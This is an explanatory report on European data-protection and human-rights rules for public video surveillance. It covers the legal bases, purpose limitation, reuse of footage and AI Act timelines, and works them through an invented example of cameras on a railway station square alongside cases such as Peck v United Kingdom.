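# Privacy and fundamental-rights requirements for public video surveillance in European and international guidance

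## Video surveillance and the texts that govern it

Video surveillance is the systematic watching or recording of a place by fixed or mobile cameras. Town councils, police forces, railway companies and shopkeepers use it to deter crime, to notice trouble as it happens, or to have footage of it afterwards. In Europe, anyone who points such cameras at a publicly accessible space must comply with data-protection law, and public bodies must also comply with human-rights law. A publicly accessible space is any place that an undetermined number of people may enter, whoever owns it.

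The laws hardly mention cameras. The detailed requirements come from non-binding guidance that interprets the law or recommends how to apply it. The central text today is *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020), issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data-protection authorities. Its requirements differ little from those of older texts. Whoever films must have a specific purpose and a proven need, show that the benefit justifies the intrusion, assess the risks beforehand, and limit how long the footage is kept and what else it may be used for. Software that counts, follows or recognises people must meet further conditions.

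### Cameras, images and who answers for them

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2010), the independent data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, defined video surveillance broadly in its guidelines. Webcams, portable cameras, infra-red cameras and cameras that take only still pictures all count if they can capture image data. Wearable cameras are a newer case, and the EDPB (2026) adopted a statement on smart glasses in October.

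Data-protection law applies once the images contain personal data, meaning information relating to a person who is or can be identified. A recognisable face always qualifies, even if nobody in the control room knows whose it is or nobody ever plays the recording back. The EDPS illustrates the second case with cameras guarding a locked archive room.

People can be identifiable even when their figures are indistinct. The EDPS gives the example of low-resolution rooftop cameras, where police investigating a serious offence might still work out who someone was from clothing, build or a bag, with the help of witnesses or other recordings. Number plates are also enough if software matches them to registered owners. The operator's intentions make no difference, so the rules cover a webcam that promotes a resort if walkers are identifiable in its pictures. According to the EDPB, the rules do not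 cover dummy cameras, which capture nothing, or footage taken from so high up that nobody could connect it with a particular person.

This definition has been under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One amendment would have let some data count as non-personal even though someone could use them to identify an individual. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the position that member states agreed in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that this position keeps the existing definition and that the European Parliament had yet to settle its own position. Planners should therefore work with the existing wording.

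The controller is the body that decides why and how to process personal data and is responsible for that processing. For a camera system, this means whoever decides to install it and runs it, and the EDPS includes senior management as well as the security department. A contractor who installs or operates the cameras on the controller's behalf is a processor, and hiring one does not relieve the controller of responsibility. Each country has an independent public supervisory authority that enforces the law and can inspect a system, order a controller to erase footage or forbid the filming. The EDPB, which Wahl describes as an assembly of these authorities and the EDPS, exists to keep their interpretation of the law consistent.

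### Why filming in public touches rights

In its *Opinion 4/2004 on the Processing of Personal Data* (2004), the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national authorities that preceded the EDPB, reasoned that people in transit through a public place may well expect less privacy there but do not expect to lose all of it. This addresses the objection that people on a public square have already given up their privacy and that a camera captures no more than any passer-by sees.

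The opening paragraphs of the EDPB's guidelines warn that video surveillance threatens anonymity. A passer-by soon forgets a stranger, but cameras in many places make it hard to move about or use a service without leaving a trace. The EDPB also expects people who know they are on camera to change their behaviour, because they are under pressure to avoid anything that might look like an anomaly. The Working Party had already linked this concern to freedom of movement, a separate right that it thought people should be able to exercise without "excessive psychological conditioning".

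The behavioural claim is the weaker of the two. The EDPB presents it as fact without citing a study, and the effect of particular cameras on what people do in a particular square would have to be measured. The case for regulation does not depend on this claim, because cameras also record people. The EDPB points out that a system collects and keeps images of every identifiable person who enters the space, and that these images reveal when people were present and how they behaved. Someone can use them for purposes that nobody on the square expected, such as marketing or checking on employees. The risk of misuse grows with the size of the space and the number of people who use it.

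In *Peck v United Kingdom* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights held that watching a public place through a camera that records nothing does not, as such, interfere with private life, but that a systematic or permanent record may. A council's camera had filmed a man on an English high street shortly after he tried to kill himself, and the council had passed the pictures to the media. The Court found that this disclosure violated the man's rights. Data-protection bodies take a broader approach. The Council of Europe's *Report containing guiding principles for the protection of individuals* (2003) covers the systematic observation of people as well as the storage of their images, and calls for respect for privacy "even in public places".

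The EDPB also argues that surveillance is not a necessity by default, and warns that if people come to treat it as one, a lack of privacy will become normal in society.

### The binding law

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with these rights only in accordance with the law, and only as far as is necessary in a democratic society for one of several listed aims, including public safety and the prevention of crime.

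Article 7 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life. Article 8 adds a separate right to the protection of personal data, which requires processing to be fair, serve specified purposes and be subject to control by an independent authority. Article 52(1) allows either right to be limited only if the law provides for the limitation, the essence of the right remains intact, and the limitation is necessary and proportionate to an aim of general interest or to the protection of other people's rights.

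Convention 108 is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. It turns the general protection of private life into specific rules for the automatic processing of personal data. The Council of Europe has confirmed that the convention covers video surveillance whenever it involves personal data.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most camera operators. It contains the principles on which the guidance builds, gives rights to the people on camera, and requires the controller to assess high-risk processing in advance. The Law Enforcement Directive applies instead when police and similar authorities process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, so the law governing a particular camera depends on who is filming and why.

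The EU's AI Act is relevant only when software analyses the images. It prohibits some practices and sets conditions for uses it classes as high-risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the first prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III start on 2 December 2027. An amendment, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules to that date, partly because the technical standards were late.

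| Text | In effect | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 8 | Since 1953 | The member states of the Council of Europe |
| Convention 108 | Since 1985 | States that have ratified it, some of them outside Europe |
| EU Charter, Articles 7, 8 and 52(1) | As binding law since December 2009 | EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law |
| Law Enforcement Directive | Through national laws, due by May 2018 | Member states, which had to write its rules into their own law |
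| GDPR | Since May 2018 | Controllers and processors directly, public or private |
| AI Act | In stages from 2025 to 2028 | Providers and users of AI systems, among others |

### The guidance and its force

The Council of Europe's 2003 text is the oldest European guidance used in this report. Its twelve principles apply Convention 108 to cameras, covering matters from the choice of purpose to the right of people on film to see their images. A committee developed the principles from a report by Giovanni Buttarelli, who was then at the Italian data-protection authority. In 2010, as Assistant Supervisor, he signed the EDPS guidelines.

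The Working Party's Opinion 4/2004 interpreted the 1995 directive, which the GDPR has since replaced, so its article numbers are out of date, but much of its reasoning still holds. It warned early against what it called "dynamic-preventive surveillance", in which software picks out faces or "abnormal" conduct and raises an alarm.

The EDPS addressed its 2010 guidelines to EU institutions, under a regulation that has since been replaced. A town has no duty to follow them. They remain useful because they go through the practical decisions one at a time, including where to place each camera and when to film, and supply a sample policy and a sample public notice.

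Guidelines 3/2019 apply the GDPR to the same decisions. The EDPB published a first version for consultation in July 2019 and adopted the final one on 29 January 2020. In April 2026 it added a short summary with an action plan, *Video devices & data protection* (2026), which refers readers to the 2020 text for the full explanation. Separate guidelines, 05/2022, cover face recognition by law-enforcement authorities. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the EDPB also promised joint guidelines with the Commission, for publication in 2026, on how the AI Act and data-protection law interact.

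Besides these European texts, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, issued privacy guidelines in 1980, revised in 2013, and AI principles in 2019, revised in 2024. These recommendations express a political commitment by governments and create no legal duties for camera operators.

The EDPS guidelines are not binding, but the EDPS will take compliance with them into account when it uses its enforcement powers, which range from a warning to a ban on the processing. The guidelines are the authority's own interpretation of the law, not "definitive statements of law", and they leave each institution some discretion over the design of its system. In a letter about the draft, the EDPS (2009) explained that institutions would learn from the text which uses the EDPS was "likely to find objectionable".

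Later EDPS inspections found that the notices EU bodies gave the public fell short of the guidelines' express requirements on language, format and content, according to Your Expert Witness' *EU data protection inspections find video surveillance not adequately flagged*. Agence Europe's *Video-surveillance* (2014) reported that four bodies in Luxembourg, including the EU's Court of Justice, had carried out the recommendations the EDPS made after an inspection in April 2013.

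National authorities use guidance in a similar way. Italy's Garante drew on the Council of Europe's principles and the Working Party's documents when it wrote its own camera rules. National authorities are even more closely tied to the EDPB's guidelines, because they adopted them and also handle complaints. A town may depart from the guidelines and still be within the law, but it will have to defend its choice before an authority that helped write them.

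Courts do not have to follow guidance, and the Court of Justice has the final word on the meaning of the GDPR. Guidance often follows the courts. For example, the EDPB interprets the exemption for household filming narrowly because the Court did so in *Ryneš* (2014). A breach of the law itself can have consequences in court that go beyond data protection. The Article 29 Working Party mentions a Belgian case in which a court refused to admit images as evidence because of how they had been collected.

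It therefore helps to trace each demand in a guideline to its source. When the EDPB rejects a vague purpose, it cites Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, so a controller who states only a vague purpose is likely to be breaking binding law. The advice in its 2026 summary that a few days of storage is often sufficient is a judgement about typical cases, and a controller with an untypical case can argue against it.

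### An invented example: the station square

In this invented example, a town wants cameras on the square in front of its railway station. About 20,000 people cross the square each day. In the past year, 120 bicycle thefts and 48 assaults took place there, and 36 of the assaults happened between 22:00 and 04:00, when only 1,000 people cross. The town's first plan calls for 12 cameras that film round the clock, keeps the footage for 30 days, and gives the purpose as "public safety".

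The square is a publicly accessible space, and recognisable images of the people on it are personal data. The town is the controller because it decides why and how to film. Once the system had run for a month, it would hold images of about 600,000 crossings at any time (20,000 a day for 30 days), almost all by people who had done nothing anyone would need to look up.

The European Convention lists public safety among the kinds of aim that can justify state interference with private life, but the GDPR requires the town to state the particular aim its cameras serve. The EDPB finds "safety" and "for your safety" too unspecific. In its summary, it rejects even "property protection" and gives "preventing theft in the warehouse" as an acceptable wording.

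The town has two problems, bicycle thefts and assaults that happen mostly at night, but the plan covers both with one phrase. Readers cannot tell which cameras are meant for which problem, or why a camera meant for the night-time assaults should run at noon. They also cannot judge whether 12 cameras are too many or 30 days too long, because the plan does not specify what the cameras are supposed to achieve.

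## Finding the applicable law and the legal basis

The town in the invented example needs to know which law applies to its plan before it can correct the plan. Answering four questions in this order identifies the applicable law for most cameras in publicly accessible spaces.

1. Do the cameras capture personal data? If not, data-protection law does not apply.
2. Does a private individual film for purely personal or household purposes? If so, the GDPR does not apply.
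3. Does a police force or similar authority film in order to fight crime? If so, the national law that implements the Law Enforcement Directive applies. Otherwise the GDPR normally does.
4. Does an AI system analyse the images? If so, the AI Act applies as well.

The same recording may fall under the GDPR in a town's control room and under the Law Enforcement Directive once a detective has a copy. Under either law, the controller needs a legal basis, meaning a ground on which the law permits processing.

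### Cameras outside the GDPR

Few cameras capture no personal data and so fall outside data protection law. The EDPB's examples are dummy cameras, footage from great heights, and a car's parking camera, provided it collects no number plates or other details that could identify passers-by. The town cannot rely on this, because pictures too coarse to identify anyone would not help to find an attacker.

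The household exemption covers only natural persons, so a council or company can never use it. Its limits come largely from the *Ryneš* case, in which the Court of Justice held that constant recording which covers a public space "even partially" is not a purely household activity. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, fixed a camera to his house after unknown attackers had broken his windows several times. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. When someone broke another window, the footage led the police to two suspects. One of them questioned whether the camera was lawful, and the Czech data-protection authority found against Ryneš.

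The judgment did not make the camera illegal. The Court noted that the law let a controller rely on legitimate interests, such as protecting his family and property, so Ryneš could still argue that he had met the requirements.

For cameras inside private premises, the EDPB looks at whether the user has a personal relationship with the people on film, whether the scale or frequency suggests professional activity, and what harm the filming might do. A family that films its own fenced garden is exempt. So is a tourist who films a holiday and shows it to friends, but not one who publishes the film to an unlimited audience. Ireland's supervisory authority, the Data Protection Commission, sets out householders' duties in its *Guidance on the use of Domestic CCTV*.

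### GDPR or Law Enforcement Directive

The directive applies only if the controller is a competent authority and films to fight crime, which includes carrying out criminal penalties and protecting the public against security threats. A competent authority is a public authority with powers for these purposes, or another body to which national law has given such powers.

A shopkeeper who films to catch thieves has a law-enforcement purpose but no public powers, so the GDPR applies. The GDPR also applies when a police force films the door of its staff car park to manage parking, because that is not a law-enforcement purpose. In a 2021 Latvian case about the publication of drivers' penalty points, the Court of Justice applied the GDPR to the road safety authority, although the points served road safety and punished offences.

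Towns are harder to classify, because some have municipal police or prosecute minor offences themselves. National law determines whether a particular department is a competent authority, and aiming to reduce crime is not enough to qualify.

### Legal bases under the GDPR

Article 6(1) of the GDPR lists six legal bases. The EDPB accepts that any of them could in principle justify video surveillance, but expects that in practice controllers will use legitimate interest or public task.

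A shop, bank or railway company will usually rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis. It must need the cameras to protect a real interest, such as the security of a site where thefts have occurred, and the rights of the people filmed must not outweigh that interest.

Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when they carry out their tasks because, under Recital 47 of the GDPR, the legislature must provide by law for them to process personal data. Without this rule, a town could authorise its own surveillance by weighing its interests against those of its residents. A council might still be able to rely on legitimate interests to guard a storage depot as any owner would, but keeping order on a public square is clearly a public task.

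The town therefore needs the public-task basis, Article 6(1)(e), which must be grounded in EU or national law. Where a body's official powers do not cover cameras, the EDPB suggests that other legislation, such as health and safety law, may give "limited scope" for protecting visitors and employees. That might justify a camera at a staffed ticket counter, but it would be a weak basis for 12 cameras on an open square.

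The legal obligation basis in Article 6(1)(c) applies where national law requires a body to film, which is uncommon. It matters more when the police demand a recording and national law obliges the controller to hand it over.

Consent almost never works as a legal basis for public video surveillance. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the controller must be able to prove that each person gave it. Anyone may later withdraw consent, and the controller must then be able to show that it no longer processes that person's images. The EDPB does not accept that people consent by walking past a sign into a marked area. On the station square, the town would need consent from each of the 20,000 people who cross every day. If one in a hundred refused, the cameras would have to leave out 200 people a day. Commuters who must cross the square to catch a train also have little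 freedom to refuse.

The EDPB accepts consent from an athlete who asks for a recording to study technique. It doubts consent when a club wants to film the whole team, because a player may agree only to avoid letting the others down. Employers have the same difficulty, so the town could not rely on the consent of the cleaners who work on the square.

### What the national law must contain

European law requires a more specific legal basis for public video surveillance than a general statement that towns serve their residents. Under Recital 41 of the GDPR, the law should be clear and precise, and people should be able to foresee how it will be applied. The law must also pursue an aim of public interest and be proportionate to it. For the police, Article 8 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires national law to specify at least the objectives of the processing, the data concerned and the purposes.

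The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar standard through Article 8 of the Convention, which requires any interference to be "in accordance with the law". Since *Malone v United Kingdom* (1984), a case about telephone tapping, the Court has held that a law giving officials discretion must indicate how far that discretion extends and how they may use it. For cameras, this means residents should be able to learn from published rules who may install them, for what purposes, and within what limits.

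Article 151c of the Dutch Municipalities Act is an example of such a law. A municipal council may empower the mayor to place cameras in a public place, for a limited time, when public order requires it. The police monitor the cameras under the mayor's authority, and the law limits storage to four weeks. The 30 days in the invented town's plan would exceed that limit by two days.

In Ireland, by contrast, councils had powers to investigate and prosecute littering and illegal dumping, and some used cameras to do it. The Data Protection Commission found that the litter and waste laws did not provide an adequate basis for this, because they let councils prosecute offences but did not regulate filming. The Circular Economy Act of 2022 then added an express power to use cameras.

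Even under an adequate law, video surveillance is unlawful if the controller does not meet the law's conditions. In *Antović and Mirković v Montenegro* (2017), a university had installed cameras in lecture halls to protect people and property. National law allowed cameras for these purposes only if no other means could achieve them. The Montenegrin authority had found no evidence of danger, and the Strasbourg court held, by four votes to three, that the filming was not in accordance with the law.

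### The square under the town and under the police

Suppose that the cameras, the square and the crime figures stay the same, and only the controller changes.

| | The town runs the cameras | The police run the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Governing law | GDPR | National law implementing the Law Enforcement Directive |
| Legal basis | Public task, under a law that lets towns film public places | Police task, under a law that covers the cameras |
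| Grounds that fail | Legitimate interest, consent, powers that belong to the police | Legitimate interest, consent on its own |
| Impact assessment | Article 35 of the GDPR | Article 27 of the directive |
| Information for the public | The GDPR's full list | A shorter basic list, with further details that police may withhold to protect an investigation |
| Sorting of people | No general duty | Police must distinguish suspects, victims and others as far as possible |

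If national law gives towns the power to use cameras, the town must check each of the law's conditions, such as a council vote or a time limit. If there is no such law, rewriting the purpose or adding signs will not provide a legal basis. The town can instead improve the lighting, provide secure bicycle parking, or ask the police to assess the square under their own powers. The railway company could film its own entrance on the basis of legitimate interest, but the town's wishes would not justify extending the view across the square.

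If the police run the cameras, the town's two problems, assault and bicycle theft, both fall within the directive because they are crimes. If the town's planners later want to use the recordings to redesign the taxi rank, that use would fall under the GDPR and need its own legal basis, because it has nothing to do with crime.

### Shared cameras and the dispute in Cork

Many systems are run by more than one body. A town may own the cameras while police officers decide where to point them on weekend nights. Bodies that jointly decide why and how to film are joint controllers, and both the GDPR and the directive require them to make an arrangement that sets out who is responsible for what. Each body also needs its own legal basis, so the town cannot rely on the police's.

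The same division applies when a town gives footage to the police. The EDPB treats the disclosure as separate processing, for which the town needs a basis under the GDPR, while the directive governs what the police do with the copy. A live feed is harder to justify than a single recording because the disclosure is continuous and no particular investigation prompts it, so it needs a law that provides for standing access. The Irish Times' *Garda bosses want public’s view on the force using live CCTV* (2026) reported in August that Ireland's police, the Garda Síochána, were consulting the public on the use of live cameras run by third parties.

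In Cork, Ireland, the argument is about who may put up cameras. According to Echo Live's *City council confirms it has only one public CCTV system in Cork* (2026), that system is a community scheme in the Blackpool district. Cork Independent's *Request to meet Data Commissioner over city CCTV* (2026) reports that Labour councillor Peter Horgan brought a motion on 12 October to press the data-protection and Garda commissioners on the need for public cameras. The motion, which passed with only two votes against, also asked the data-protection commissioner to explain to the council what problems the GDPR raises when gardaí use private cameras.

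Horgan complained about delay. John Stapleton, a council director, had answered that a scheme for the Loughmahon Park area depended on an unfinished government code of practice. Horgan had received the same answer, word for word, 234 days earlier. Brian McCarthy of the Solidarity party voted against the motion, arguing that it would erode oversight of cameras in public spaces. Horgan denied this.

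The Data Protection Commission's earlier decisions suggest that the GDPR is not the main obstacle. In 2018 it took the view that data-protection law did not prevent community schemes, as long as the Garda Commissioner had authorised them and a local authority accepted the duties of controller. In December 2021, however, it fined Limerick City and County Council €110,000 after an inquiry into its surveillance, which included cameras without a valid legal basis.

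Cork's officials were therefore right to wait, even if the delay reflects badly on those drafting the rules. In December, Cork Independent's *Public CCTV still not allowed in city* (2026) reported that the association of Irish council chief executives still had not fully approved guidelines on local authorities' responsibilities. Elsewhere in the county, existing cameras were switched off. The Southern Star's *Public consultation opens to help reboot switched-off West Cork CCTV* described a system that could not restart until it had a code of conduct.

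### When software brings in the AI Act

The AI Act broadly defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Software trained to detect people or fights normally meets this definition, while a camera that switches on at a fixed hour does not. Most of the Act's duties, however, depend on what the system is used for.

The main high-risk uses of cameras in Annex III are remote biometric identification, sorting people by sensitive traits inferred from their bodies, and emotion recognition. The annex also lists some law-enforcement uses, but not simple people counting.

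The AI Act leaves the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive unaffected, apart from narrow exceptions for bias correction and for testing in supervised trials (Article 2(7), as amended, EUR-Lex). A town whose software meets every requirement of the AI Act therefore still needs a legal basis under data-protection law for filming a public square.

Two packages of amendments are both called the "Digital Omnibus", which has caused confusion. The one on AI is law. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start, and moved the start dates for cameras and other uses.

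| Date | What starts | Effect on a camera operator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions | Some uses of face recognition and emotion recognition are banned |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules | Operators must generally tell people if software reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric traits |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-made child abuse material and intimate images without consent | None for ordinary surveillance |
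| 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | High-risk rules for Annex III | Duties for users of listed systems, including the FRIA for public bodies |
| 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Rarely relevant to cameras on a square |
| 2 August 2030 | End of the grace period for public authorities | Older high-risk systems must comply |

The grace period applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the rules start, as long as their design does not change significantly. It applies by type and model, so if a supplier sold the first unit of a recognition system in November 2027, a town could buy an identical one in 2029 and have until August 2030 to comply. The bans and the GDPR would apply to it from the first day.

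In October 2026, the European Parliament counted only one published technical standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the others still in development. A supplier selling software to a town in 2027 may therefore have few agreed standards to follow.

The package on AI now requires users of AI systems to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the original text required them to ensure a sufficient level of it. The package also lets users process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. A town could use this exception to check whether its software makes more errors with one ethnic group. Planners can compare the wording in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

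The package that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal. The EDPB and the EDPS gave their joint opinion on 11 February 2026, according to a note by the Council of the EU. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported that the member states' position adds wording on pseudonymisation, a technique that makes it harder to link data to a person. According to White, the next step is negotiations between the EU institutions. Under the current GDPR, a town that replaced faces with codes but kept the means to trace the codes back to people would still hold personal data.

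## Setting the purpose and limiting reuse of footage

Once the town has a law that allows it to film, it must also comply with the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR. The controller must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. In its 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, the Article 29 Working Party put specifying the purpose first, because the stated purpose determines which data the controller may collect and how long it may keep them.

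### Writing a purpose that an auditor can test

A purpose must be detailed enough to show which uses it covers and which it does not. The Working Party thought that "marketing", "IT-security" and "future research" would usually be too vague without further detail. It did not ask for long texts, and warned that legalistic ones can hide more than they explain.

The EDPB says controllers should record the purposes of each camera in use in writing before filming starts. A controller can use one entry for cameras that serve the same purpose. A sign or policy that gives only "safety" as the purpose is too vague, and it also breaches the duty to process data lawfully, fairly and transparently.

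Authorities differ on how much detail is enough. The CNPD, Luxembourg's supervisory authority, accepts "ensure the safety of staff and customers" in its *Principle of purpose*, although the EDPB rejects similar wording. The Luxembourg wording does identify the people to protect, though not the danger. Some towns have used far broader wording. *Provvedimento 11 aprile 2024 n. 234* (2024), a decision of the Italian authority, Garante Privacy, quotes a 2005 municipal regulation that allowed cameras to monitor the town's territory and the inside and outside of its public buildings, a purpose broad enough to cover almost any municipal camera.

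The EDPS gives the most practical advice. The controller should name the types of incident it expects, such as bicycle theft, and state whether the cameras are meant to deter, prevent, investigate or help prosecute them. The choice matters because, as the EDPS observes, cameras often only help to investigate an incident afterwards. A town that promises prevention may need someone watching the screens who can send help, while one that wants evidence needs recordings clear enough to identify a suspect.

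Suppose the town in the invented example marks last year's incidents on a plan of the station square and compares their locations with the 12 camera positions.

| Cameras | View | Incidents in the past year | Purpose the town can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Bicycle racks | 120 bicycle thefts | To identify people who steal bicycles from the racks, by giving the police recordings of reported thefts |
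| 3–6 | Night-bus stop, taxi rank and the path between them | 36 assaults between 22:00 and 04:00, 5 at other times | To let an operator call the police to assaults between 22:00 and 04:00, and to preserve evidence of them |
| 7–10 | Café terrace, fountain and shopfronts | 7 assaults, all outside those hours | None that matches the two problems |
| 11–12 | The whole square from above | None that another camera would miss | None |

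Half the cameras, numbers 7 to 12, no longer have a purpose because they help with neither bicycle theft nor night-time assault. The town could add a third purpose to cover the seven scattered assaults, but it would then have to show that one or two incidents a year in each camera's view justify a camera. Cameras 3 to 6 stay in the plan, but their purpose covers only 22:00 to 04:00.

An auditor can check the new wording against results, which was not possible with "public safety". If the town gave the police video of 90 thefts in a year and the police identified nobody from it, the first purpose would have failed, and the town would have to explain why the cameras should stay.

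The Working Party held that a controller who fails to state its purpose properly may not then use the data as it likes, so a town gains no freedom to reuse footage by leaving the purpose vague. The authority will work out the actual purpose from the facts and from what the people concerned could reasonably expect.

### Testing a new use

The law allows operators to reuse recordings for a new purpose unless that purpose is incompatible with the original one. The Article 29 Working Party (2013) defended this flexibility, arguing that data already gathered may be useful in ways nobody foresaw. The CNPD is stricter and tells camera operators that they may not later use a system for any other purpose. Its rule is a sensible default for a control room, but the GDPR is more permissive.

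Article 6(4) allows a change of purpose if the person consents, or if EU or national law provides for it and is a necessary and proportionate means of protecting an important aim, such as the prosecution of crime. Otherwise, the controller must weigh at least five factors:

1. The link between the old purpose and the new one. The further apart they are, the harder the reuse is to defend.
2. The context of collection, especially the relationship between the controller and the people concerned. The test is what a reasonable person in their position would expect.
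3. The nature of the data, with particular care for sensitive data and data about offences.
4. The possible consequences for the people concerned. The Working Party counted distress at losing control of one's data as well as measurable harm.
5. The safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

The Working Party applied its version of this test to a company that had put a camera at its entrance, with a sign saying it was there for security. The recordings showed the receptionist smoking and chatting near the door, and other evidence showed that she was missing telephone calls. The Working Party found strong signs that using the footage against her would be incompatible with the security purpose. Checking whether someone answers the telephone has nothing to do with security, she had no reason to expect it, and she could face disciplinary action from an employer over whom she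 had little power. The EDPS applies the same limit to EU institutions, but allows them to use security footage in disciplinary cases after a physical security incident or, exceptionally, where there is criminal behaviour. On the station square, the town could not use the cameras it installed to prevent theft to check when the cleaners arrive.

The EDPB gives examples involving a camera installed at a car-park barrier to settle damage claims. If a car hits the barrier and the operator sends the recording to a lawyer to pursue the claim, the purpose has not changed. If the operator instead posts the recording online for amusement, the new purpose is incompatible with the original one, and the operator would also struggle to find a legal basis for publishing it.

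There is some doubt about whether a compatible reuse needs its own legal basis. Recital 50 of the GDPR suggests that it does not, while the EDPB requires one for every disclosure to a third party. A town that follows the EDPB will satisfy either reading.

### Peck v United Kingdom

The European Court of Human Rights considered a more serious counterpart to the online-amusement example in *Peck v. the United Kingdom* (2003). Brentwood Borough Council, in Essex, England, had town-centre cameras whose operator had a direct link to the police. At 11.30 p.m. on 20 August 1995, Geoffrey Peck, who had depression, walked down the High Street with a kitchen knife and tried to kill himself by cutting his wrists. The operator saw a man with a knife and called the police, who took the knife and gave him medical help. They detained him under mental health law and released him without charge after a doctor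 examined him.

The system had worked well up to this point, but in September the council decided to publicise it. Its newsletter, "CCTV News", printed two stills of Peck with his face unmasked, beside an article about a dangerous situation that cameras and police had defused. One local newspaper put a still on its front page, and another ran one under the headline "Gotcha". Anglia Television showed the footage to about 350,000 viewers with his face masked, but he was still recognisable by his hairstyle and moustache. The council also gave the footage to the producers of a BBC programme, "Crime Beat", which averaged 9.2 million viewers. The trailers did not mask him at all, and friends and relatives recognised him. He had first learned of the publicity when a neighbour told his partner about seeing him on television. He later asked, "Didn't anyone wonder what effect this could have", a remark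 that the Council of Europe's *Peck v. the United Kingdom* quotes from The Independent.

The English courts found that the council had the power to release the pictures and had not acted irrationally. In Strasbourg, the government argued that Peck had acted in public and that the broadcasts merely showed a public event to more people. The Court disagreed because far more people had seen him than if only passers-by and security guards had been watching, and he could not have foreseen this.

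Peck did not complain about the recording itself, and accepted that the camera may have saved his life. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether the recording interfered with his rights, so the judgment does not approve recording in general.

The Court accepted that the disclosure had a basis in law and pursued a legitimate aim, since publicity could make the cameras a better deterrent. It found the disclosure disproportionate because the council could have publicised its system without exposing him. The council could have identified him through the police and asked for his consent, masked the pictures itself, or taken proper care that the media masked them, for example by demanding written undertakings. It had asked the broadcasters orally to mask him, and there was no evidence that it had asked one of the newspapers at all. The Court found violations of the right to private life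 and the right to an effective remedy, and awarded Peck €11,800 for distress, plus costs.

Peck's case is useful for applying Article 6(4) today. The council could show a real link between filming and publicity, but that did not justify releasing the footage, because the consequences for Peck were severe and the safeguards were poor.

### Handing footage to the police

The EDPB distinguishes two cases in which footage goes to the police. In the first, the police ask a shopkeeper for a recording that shows a wallet theft at the entrance. If national law obliges the shopkeeper to cooperate, that obligation is the legal basis, and the change of purpose is usually unproblematic because it follows from the law. In the second, the shopkeeper notices something suspicious and sends the recording unasked. The legal basis is then usually legitimate interest, which generally requires a reasonable suspicion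 that someone has committed a crime.

The second route is narrower for the town, which cannot use legitimate interest for its public tasks and so needs a rule of national law that lets it report crimes and attach the evidence. Before releasing any recording, the control room should therefore identify which provision requires or allows the disclosure, and which camera and period the investigation concerns. It should release only the footage from that camera and period.

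Police can reasonably object that such limits matter little once footage exists. If a camera installed because of bicycle theft has recorded a rape, the intrusion on passers-by has already happened, and withholding the recording would do little for them and might leave the attacker free. British law largely accepts this argument. Article 8A of the UK's version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has its own test for a new purpose. The test starts with the same factors, the link between the purposes and the context of collection, but an annex treats reuse that is necessary to detect or investigate crime as compatible.

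EU law reaches much the same result for a single recording in a serious case, if a law authorises the handover. The Court of Justice has set limits on such laws. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* describes a Swedish civil dispute in which one party wanted a staff register compiled for tax control. The Court held that Article 6(3) and (4) applied to the change of purpose, so the change had to be necessary and proportionate. The journal article *Quo Vadis Purpose Limitation*, which discusses this ruling, finds that the principle's current wording in EU law raises questions about the function of the compatibility test.

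The argument fails when the police use it to justify more filming or longer storage. Any recording might one day help to solve a serious crime, so by that reasoning no footage would ever need to be erased. Serious crime does not exempt the police from legal limits either. In *Perry v The United Kingdom*, also from 2003, police wanted witnesses to identify a robbery suspect who had repeatedly failed to attend identification parades. They adjusted a security camera at the police station to film him secretly and showed the footage to witnesses, which helped to convict him. The Strasbourg court found a violation because the filming broke the police's own code of practice and so was not in accordance with the law.

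### Footage as material for software

Developers need realistic images to train and test software, and a town's archive contains many of them. The leading judgment on copying existing data for technical purposes is the CJEU's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság*, decided in October 2022. Digi, a Hungarian telecommunications company, had copied customer data into a separate database to run tests and correct errors. The law firm Bird & Bird's note *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* explains that the Court held that purpose limitation does not prevent this if the new use is compatible under Article 6(4). The Court saw a specific link between the tests and the original purpose, because correcting errors helped Digi provide the service its customers had paid for. However, Digi was not allowed to keep the copy after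 the tests were finished.

A town could probably copy a few clips to find out why its recorder drops images at night, if it deleted them afterwards. Using footage to train a supplier's product for sale to other towns is much harder to defend, because the people filmed gain nothing from it and have no reason to expect it. The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible in principle with the original purpose, subject to safeguards, but a town must still show that it has a legal basis for the research.

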